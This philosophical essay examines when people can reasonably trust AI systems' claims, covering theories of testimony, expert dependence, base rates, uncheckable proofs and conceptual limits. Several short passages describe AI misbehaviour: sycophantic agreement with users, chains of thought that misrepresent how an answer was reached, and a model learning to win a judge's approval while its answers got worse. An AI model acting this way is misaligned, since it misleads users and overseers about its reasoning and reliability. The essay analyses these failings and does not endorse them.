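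Part of the dispute is about credit. Tao accepts that formal verification shows a proof to be correct, but would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This rule would encourage people to do the slower stages that follow a first proof, which currently bring less prestige than finding it. It would also delay the formal publication of true results that others could already use.

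The Riemann hypothesis was useful as soon as people knew it was true, because the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it no longer needed the assumption. The company Axiom even extended the method before anyone had fully explained it. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom adapted it to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the new result still depends on three published theorems. But a number theorist who wants to know whether the same idea would work on a different problem must either ask an AI system to try it or wait until someone can explain why the ceiling holds.

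## When is it reasonable to take such a mind's word?

A number theorist who asks an AI system whether the method behind the Riemann proof would work on another problem may get only a yes or a no, with nothing to check, and then has to decide whether to believe the answer. People make the same decision whenever they rely on testimony, the philosophical term for someone's word taken as a reason to believe something.

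### Two views of testimony

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs independent reasons to think a speaker is reliable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a friend says he has a new puppy. The listener hears the words, remembers that the friend has usually told the truth about such things, and infers that there is a puppy. On this view, testimony "reduces" to perception, memory and inference.

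Some reductionists think the listener must first have reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. Hardly anyone could meet this requirement, because checking what one person says often means asking another. Others require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Even that may be too much to ask of a three-year-old who believes a parent, or of a traveller who asks a stranger for directions.

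Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, which philosophers call a defeater. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may believe the descriptions until looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Critics object that this view makes people gullible, since it seems to let them believe any blogger they know nothing about.

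### A diary from another planet

Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* quotes a case that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey devised to show that having no reason for doubt is not enough to make it reasonable to take someone's word. Sam is walking through a forest and sees an alien drop a book. Sam can tell that it is an alien, but knows nothing about its planet or its kind. The book looks like a diary in English, and after reading the first page Sam believes that tigers ate some of the aliens while they were exploring Earth. The belief is true, and the alien is a reliable writer.

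Lackey thinks it is still irrational for Sam to believe the diary's claim about tigers. The aliens might normally deceive each other, their language might be "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses "not" to affirm things, or their diaries might be what people would call science fiction. Sam has no evidence for any of this, so there seems to be no defeater, and non-reductionists apparently have to say that Sam knows about the tigers. Lackey concludes that the listener needs at least some positive reason for trust. Lackey's hybrid view also requires the speaker to be reliable, so the listener's reasons can be weaker than reductionists demand.

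Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. Like most adults, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong. Sam also knows that this source is completely new. These two facts together should make Sam doubt the diary, though neither would be enough alone. If Sam had found a similar diary without seeing an alien, Sam could reasonably have assumed that a person wrote it. A four-year-old who saw the alien but knew little about lying or fiction could also learn from the diary. On this account, people who know more about testimony need more before they can trust a strange source.

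Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, objects that this treats Sam's experience unevenly, applying what he knows about false testimony to the alien but not his experience that testimony is usually true. If experience with people is a guide to aliens, it should also support trusting them; otherwise, Sam is in the same position as the four-year-old. Malagutti concludes that only Tyler Burge's version of non-reductionism, which does not base the right to believe on experience, can answer Lackey.

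The uneven treatment may be reasonable, though. Someone who has safely eaten mushrooms from a shop for years, and knows that some mushrooms are poisonous, should hesitate over an unfamiliar one in a forest, because the warning still applies there even though the shop's good record does not. If so, reductionists and non-reductionists give adults much the same advice about a new kind of mind, to find out more about it before taking its word.

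Language models are less foreign than the alien, because they learned from human writing and people have used them for years. But Lackey's doubt about the diary also applies to a model's chain of thought, which looks like a record of how the model reached its answer but sometimes isn't one.

### Depending on experts

People also believe experts whose reasons they could never follow. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is rational if they have good reasons to believe the expert has good reasons. Hardwig believes relativity is correct but cannot read the mathematics that supports it. Someone who refused to rely on any expert would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

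Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and teams then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the group arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know such results without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows them.

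Hardwig thinks a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When an AI system finds something new, the chain may end with the system. If the system has written a formal proof, that proof is the evidence, and a program can check it. If it has given only an answer, people cannot tell whether it had good evidence.

### Choosing between experts who are not human

Hardwig admits that laypeople are in trouble when the best experts disagree. Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments, signs of bias, and track records.

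A novice usually cannot judge an expert's technical claims, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. With language models, smooth replies are almost no evidence, since the models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Unanswered objections are still some evidence, but less if the models have been trained to win arguments.

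Agreement among experts adds little evidence when the experts are not independent. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that many people repeat without checking. Several language models that share training data can resemble the people repeating the rumour. The comparison of forecasts from three companies' models showed that consulting three models can add little to consulting one.

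Credentials are also harder to interpret when they belong to an AI system. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but people who pass it have usually learned much of the rest during their training. An AI system might pass the same exam and fail at something any doctor could do. Its exam results still help novices decide whether to trust its answers to similar questions, but they should be more careful about generalising from those results.

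An AI system can be biased even though it has no salary or reputation to protect. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) mentions that language models can be sycophantic, and a model that tends to agree with its users is a poor source of second opinions. Novices can also ask whether the company that built the system would profit from a particular answer.

Of the usual reasons for taking someone's word, a track record carries over best to machines. In one respect a machine's record is better evidence than a person's, because testers can ask the same system thousands of questions and users all over the world can compare the mistakes they find. But the record may stop being a good guide when the developer replaces the system with a new version.

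### Is it testimony at all?

Most philosophers' accounts of testimony require the speaker to have certain beliefs or intentions, or to take responsibility for what they say. If AI systems meet none of these requirements, their output is not testimony, and believing it may be more like believing a thermometer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument's reading is justified if the instrument is reliable and the user has good reason to think so, such as having seen it work.

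In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) reports an objection from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so if reliability means perfect accuracy, nobody could learn the time from a clock. Iizuka answers that people read a clock as giving the approximate time. They can even learn the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast if they know about the error. The clock has to be consistent, and the user has to interpret it correctly.

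Iizuka suggests that people can use a language model in the same way. When ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often chose the wrong word for "reliabilism". A user who has learned which wrong words to expect can replace them. A user who interprets the output this way treats the model as an instrument, while one who simply believes the output treats it as a testifier. Iizuka's distinction depends on what the user does, so the same system can be both an instrument and a testifier.

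Others defend machine testimony more directly. According to Iizuka, Christopher Green argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* that a machine's output counts as testimony if believing it involves the same content, abilities and experience for the listener as believing a person. Billy Wheeler instead asks whether the machine can deceive or withhold information, and thinks some can. Freiman places AI output between a person's words and an instrument's reading, and calls it "quasi-testimony". Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony and argues that this extra category is unnecessary. Bell doubts that redefining terms will do much to settle when to rely on AI, and proposes treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers wherever the comparison is useful.

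### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine cannot by itself give anyone a reason for belief. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. Someone who says a wire is copper is also committed to saying it conducts electricity, and others can ask for reasons. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but does not try to leave, has not grasped what the words commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady add that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, a claim most writers on AI ethics accept. If so, machines cannot assert anything.

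Sparrow and Flenady compare AI systems to Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has made no claim and cannot defend one. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's output becomes a reason people can offer each other only when someone vouches for the machine. The "testimony gap" arises when the person who vouches has no way to verify the output, or when others hold someone responsible who never agreed to vouch for it.

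Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone with a record of sound judgement can vouch for a machine without understanding everything inside it, if they have watched it work reliably for a long time. They also accept that a parrot that reliably squawks "red" when it sees red is evidence of something red. So their argument allows people to learn from a machine they have tested, but relying on the machine does not excuse them if they are wrong. Vouching matters less when the machine provides something to check. For example, a mathematician could check a valid proof even if it came from a parrot that no one had vouched for.

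### Can a source pass on what it does not know?

Many philosophers have thought that a listener can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by comparing it to memory, since people cannot know something by remembering it unless they knew it before.

The idea resembles counter-closure, the principle that people can know a conclusion by inferring it from a premise only if they know the premise. This principle is doubtful. Suppose a teacher counts 31 children in a class and infers that a box of 50 pencils is enough for them. The teacher has miscounted, and there are only 30 children. The teacher does not know the premise, because it is false, but still seems to know that there are enough pencils.

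Lackey has a similar objection to the principle about testimony. Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils what the textbooks say about human evolution but does not believe it, and so does not know it. Her pupils can apparently still learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

If this is right, an AI system without beliefs could pass on what scientists have already found. The case is less clear when the system reports something new. Biologists know the evidence behind Stella's lesson, but perhaps nobody knows the evidence for the system's result. A person could still learn from the result, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer, but they would be relying on their evidence about the system rather than on knowledge it passed on.

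### A surprising result from a reliable system

Suppose a system correctly judges 95% of the true conjectures in some field and 95% of the false ones. It reports that a conjecture is true, but before the report, experts would have given conjectures of this kind a 1% chance of being true.

Of 100,000 such conjectures, about 1,000 are true, and the system correctly labels 950 of them as true. It also labels 4,950 of the 99,000 false ones as true, so only 950 of its 5,900 positive reports, or about 16%, are correct. If the experts had given the conjecture a 10% chance of being true beforehand, a positive report would have raised this to 68%. It would have reached 95% only if they had started at 50%.

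A low starting chance does not always make a report doubtful. Suppose a newspaper prints the right lottery result 95% of the time and reports that ticket 417 out of 1,000 has won. That ticket had only a 0.1% chance of winning, but a reader can be 95% confident in the report, because a mistaken report would probably have named a different ticket. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistake about a false conjecture is a report that it is true.

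The reader might ask the system to argue for the surprising result and believe it only if the argument is convincing. The table shows what happens to the 5,900 positive reports:

| Arguments that convince the reader | True results believed | False results believed | Share of believed results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for true results, 10% for false | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| 90% for true results, 50% for false | 855 | 2,475 | 26% |
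| 90% for true results, 90% for false | 855 | 4,455 | 16% |
| 80% for true results, 90% for false | 760 | 4,455 | 15% |

In the first row, the reader's judgement helps a great deal. Iizuka uses the same kind of calculation to show that a good filter can make up for a poor source. If 60% of a system's claims are true and the reader judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the claims the reader believes are true.

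The system's accuracy is 95% in every row, but this advantage disappears as the system gets better at arguing for false results. In the third row, a convincing argument is no evidence that a result is true. In the last row, it is slight evidence against the result, which could happen if the true results had difficult proofs and the false ones had simple, attractive arguments.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a convincing AI argument can be a poor guide to the truth. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a single AI adviser's case became no more accurate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model without an opponent, and it won better verdicts from its judge, another model, even as its answers got worse. Such training could move a system down the table, although people might be harder or easier to fool than the model judge.

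Iizuka points out that nobody knows whether AI systems give the same signs of error as people do, and that users who unconsciously treat a program as a person may look for the wrong signs when deciding whether to believe it.

### What each view requires

Suppose the system's report reaches someone who cannot check the conjecture. The main views set different conditions for believing it:

| View | What has to be in place |
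|---|---|
| Reductionism | Independent evidence that the system is reliable on questions like this |
| Non-reductionism, with Perrine's reply | No remaining reason for doubt, including doubts that arise because the source is new |
| Lackey's hybrid view | A system that is in fact reliable, and at least some reason to trust it |
| The instrument view | Output that depends on the facts in a consistent way, and a user who interprets it correctly |
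| Sparrow and Flenady | A suitably qualified person who vouches for the system and answers for its mistakes |
| Knowledge only from those who know | A source that knows the result itself, which excludes any system that knows nothing |

The 1% starting chance matters whichever of these views is right. Reductionists would weigh it against the system's record, and non-reductionists could treat it as a reason for doubt. Someone who vouched for the system because of its 95% record would also have to explain why that record was enough for a result this unlikely. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy agreed, the chance that the conjecture is true would rise from 16% to only about 78%.

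## Is there reasoning that no human could ever check?

Someone who takes an AI system's word for a theorem could often have checked it with more time, a bigger computer or a few years of study. Some reasoning might be impossible to check even then, because it is too long for anyone to get through or uses a concept no human mind can form. Logicians have proved exact results about the length of proofs, but philosophers still disagree about whether there are concepts people could never learn.

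### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

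A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that no colouring works for the first 7,825 means ruling out 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers' program divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers in each. The fixed colours force others. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is blue too, 13 has to be red. The program divided each case further and followed the consequences until some triple ended up all one colour. This took 800 processors about two days.

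The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, or 14 when compressed. That was still too much to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. A person who read 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read the full version. If a million people took one case each, they could read it in about nine months of eight-hour days.

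Each step in this proof is elementary, but nobody would have time to check them all. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified program confirmed a rebuilt version of the proof in 2,608 days of processor time. People still have to trust the translation of the problem into logical conditions, but Heule and colleagues did the translation with a 19-line program that a person can read.

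They call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". Their computer did find a clue to why the colouring fails at 7,825. In every suitable colouring up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can have neither colour. Anyone can check the two sums, but it takes a computer to show that *every* suitable colouring has this pattern. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

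### A short truth with an enormous proof

Some proofs are too long even for computers. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Let G be this sentence:

> This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than 10^100 symbols.

Logicians can write such a sentence because they give every formula and every proof a code number, so a statement about numbers can also describe formulas. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked in Lean the construction that makes a formula refer to itself. The rest of the argument has four steps:

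1. **G is true.** Suppose it were false. Then Peano arithmetic would have a proof of G with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation. It would therefore also prove that G has a short proof, which means that G is false, and so it would contradict itself. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, G is true.
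2. **Peano arithmetic proves G.** There are only finitely many strings of symbols shorter than 10^100. A proof can go through them one by one and confirm that none of them proves G.
3. **Every such proof is enormous.** There may be a cleverer method than going through all the strings, but since G is true, no proof of it in Peano arithmetic has fewer than 10^100 symbols. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write the proof down even with one symbol on each atom.
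4. **A stronger theory proves G briefly.** Add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Step 1 then becomes a proof of G, and it takes a few pages at most.

Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that stronger systems can shorten proofs like this. According to *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008), he gave no proof, and Parikh supplied one in 1973. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) credits Gödel with discovering that the saving can outgrow any computable function, which means that any computable limit someone proposes will be too low for some theorem.

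G is an artificial example, but Harvey Friedman found more natural ones. One concerns lists of trees, which are branching diagrams of dots and lines. The first tree has at most 11 dots, the second at most 12, and so on. If the list is long enough, some tree on it fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove that some length is enough, but the shortest proof has at least A(1000) symbols. Here A(0) is 1, and each later value is 2 raised to the power of the one before, so the next values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits. In second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, the proof is short.

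### What a short proof costs

A reasoner with stronger assumptions could therefore prove in a few pages something that nobody could prove from the usual axioms. A person could check those pages in an afternoon, but would learn only that the theorem is true if the assumptions are.

For G, the extra assumption is that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for assuming this. They have used the axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved their consistency from a different principle about a certain infinite ordering. If an AI system offered an unfamiliar axiom, people might have no such grounds for accepting it. The short proofs it allowed would not be evidence for it, because an axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement easy to prove, including false ones.

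*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) shows how a proof can be made so much shorter. If a theory proves that a system is consistent, it can use that general result, instead of an enormous number of separate checks, to prove that the system has no contradiction shorter than n symbols. The length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in n, which is 333 in binary for n = 10^100.

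The checker can sometimes accept a result without knowing that the new axiom is true. For a claim like G, it is enough that the assumptions are consistent with one another. G is about every string below a certain length, so if it were false, a calculation could find a counterexample. Any theory that includes Peano arithmetic could prove the result of that calculation, so a theory that also proved G would contradict itself.

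Changing the axioms can sometimes make proofs much shorter without adding any risk. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* compares two sets of axioms for the addition of whole numbers. For one series of theorems, the proofs from one set stay fairly short, while those from the other grow at least doubly exponentially. Both sets describe the same arithmetic, so once people have verified that they are equivalent, they can rely on the shorter proofs.

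### Facts that human concepts might not reach

Faster computers would not help a person who lacked a necessary concept. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that there may be facts that people could never represent, even if the species lasted forever. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. People can study a bat's brain and measure its calls, but Nagel thinks they cannot conceive of what the sonar is like for the bat. Intelligent Martians might be equally unable to imagine human experience, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing definite to imagine.

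Nagel's example is only about experience. He grants that a Martian without sight could understand a rainbow or lightning as a physical event. A theorem or the shape of a protein is more like lightning than like experience, so a checker could confirm a reasoner's claim about it without knowing what, if anything, it is like to be that reasoner.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form concepts only of what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could not explain much of what it saw, but it might still sense that something needed explaining. He believes people are in the same position when they try to explain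 how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain.

McGinn admits that the long failure to solve the problem is only suggestive. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry object that people may be able to state a true theory even if it never makes intuitive sense to them. A scientific team could then have the right account of consciousness while every member found it baffling. Something similar happened in November 2026, when computers confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain why the theorem was true.

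Science may depend on who does it. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher describes science as an interaction between nature and inquirers, so its results reflect the inquirers' bodies and societies as well as the world. He concludes that we must presume that the science of remote aliens is inaccessible from our position, like the science of the remote future. In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might understand even time and causality differently.

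The comparison with the future makes Rescher's conclusion less bleak than it sounds. Isaac Newton could not have understood quantum theory with what was known in 1700, but later physicists reached it step by step, and students now learn it in a few years. Humans might learn alien science in the same way, as grandmasters partly learned AlphaZero's chess ideas by studying them.

### Recognising thought without translating it

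Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that anyone could ever find a mind whose concepts were wholly different from ours. If nobody could translate any of the sounds a creature made, he thinks people would have no good reason to regard the sounds as speech, because they could not say what the creature believed or intended.

Davidson's argument depends on how interpretation works. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" differently. The listener can choose between these explanations only because the two of them agree about nearly everything else. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a language has to assume that its speakers are mostly right, since otherwise the interpreter could not work out what they mean or what they believe. Govier treats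 charity as one guide among several, but Davidson holds that an interpreter cannot do without it.

A chain of translators may not solve this problem. Suppose people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how people would know that the Saturnians were translating, and not doing something else that people had misunderstood. The same doubt arises when one AI system explains another's reasoning, though people can reduce it by testing whether the explanations lead to correct predictions.

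Davidson argues that translation cannot fail totally, but he accepts that it can fail locally, against a background of success. A local failure can be enough to prevent someone from checking an argument. If people understand 999 of its 1,000 premises but cannot translate a concept in the last one, they cannot tell whether the conclusion follows from true premises.

Translating a claim also does not give anyone the reasons for believing it. In an example from *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, a child who plays chess can follow the reasons why a player can force checkmate in two moves, but cannot follow the longer justification for checkmate in four. The child understands both claims equally well.

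### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that human brains can think anything that any other mind can, including an artificial one, given enough speed and memory, which technology can supply. His reason is that all thinking is computation, and any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other.

Deutsch has also answered the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he says that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them. If people lack something else, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation they could reach, and he considers accepting this close to believing in the supernatural.

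The argument from computation shows less than it seems to, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could do every multiplication in the small network that adds by turning a circle and get the right sum without noticing that the network uses a circle. Readers who discuss the passage make a similar objection, though one points out that Deutsch does not simply equate computing with explaining.

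If he does not, his claim that people can understand every explanation needs support beyond the comparison with the supernatural. Electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys cannot understand them, and something that people cannot understand might not be supernatural either. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike monkeys, have a general ability to create explanations. He thinks this ability arrived in a single jump, but he calls some of his assumptions about that jump tentative.

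In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch adds that if some concept required a special part of the brain, an artificial device could do the same job. A person with such a device might then understand the concept but be unable to explain it to anyone without one, just as an engineer cannot explain the mathematics of semiconductors to a five-year-old. In that case, everyone else would still have to take someone's word for it.

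### Proved limits and conjectured ones

These limits differ in how well people have established them and in what tools can do about them:

| Possible limit | How well established | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a 200-terabyte proof | Simple arithmetic | A program, or a very large team |
| Some theorems have no proof from given axioms that would fit in the universe | Proved, if the axioms are consistent | Stronger axioms, if there are grounds for them |
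| People cannot conceive of some experiences | Argued by Nagel | Nothing known; physical facts about the creature remain open to study |
| People cannot grasp some explanations | Argued by McGinn, denied by Deutsch | Tests of what the explanation predicts |
| Some thought is wholly untranslatable | Davidson argues that nobody could recognise it | Nothing, if it exists |

New axioms cannot remove the limit on proof length. Suppose that, for some consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, a formula took the size of a theorem and gave the greatest length its shortest proof could have. A computer could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so no such formula exists. Any such set of axioms that a computer can list will have some fairly short theorems whose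 shortest proofs are far too long to write down.

This limit applies to AI systems as well as people, so no AI system will ever go through a proof of 10^100 symbols. A system that runs for a month can take only a month's worth of steps, and if it records them as a formal proof, another computer can usually check them in a manageable time. Checking the Pythagorean triples proof took less than half as much processor time as the search.

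It is much harder to find out whether there are concepts that people cannot grasp. Nobody can settle the matter with an example, because people could grasp any concept that someone could explain to them. We could only observe that people keep failing to understand something, which is true of every unsolved problem until somebody solves it. John Locke thought that a true science of matter would always be beyond human beings, and McGinn, who discusses his view with sympathy, accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.
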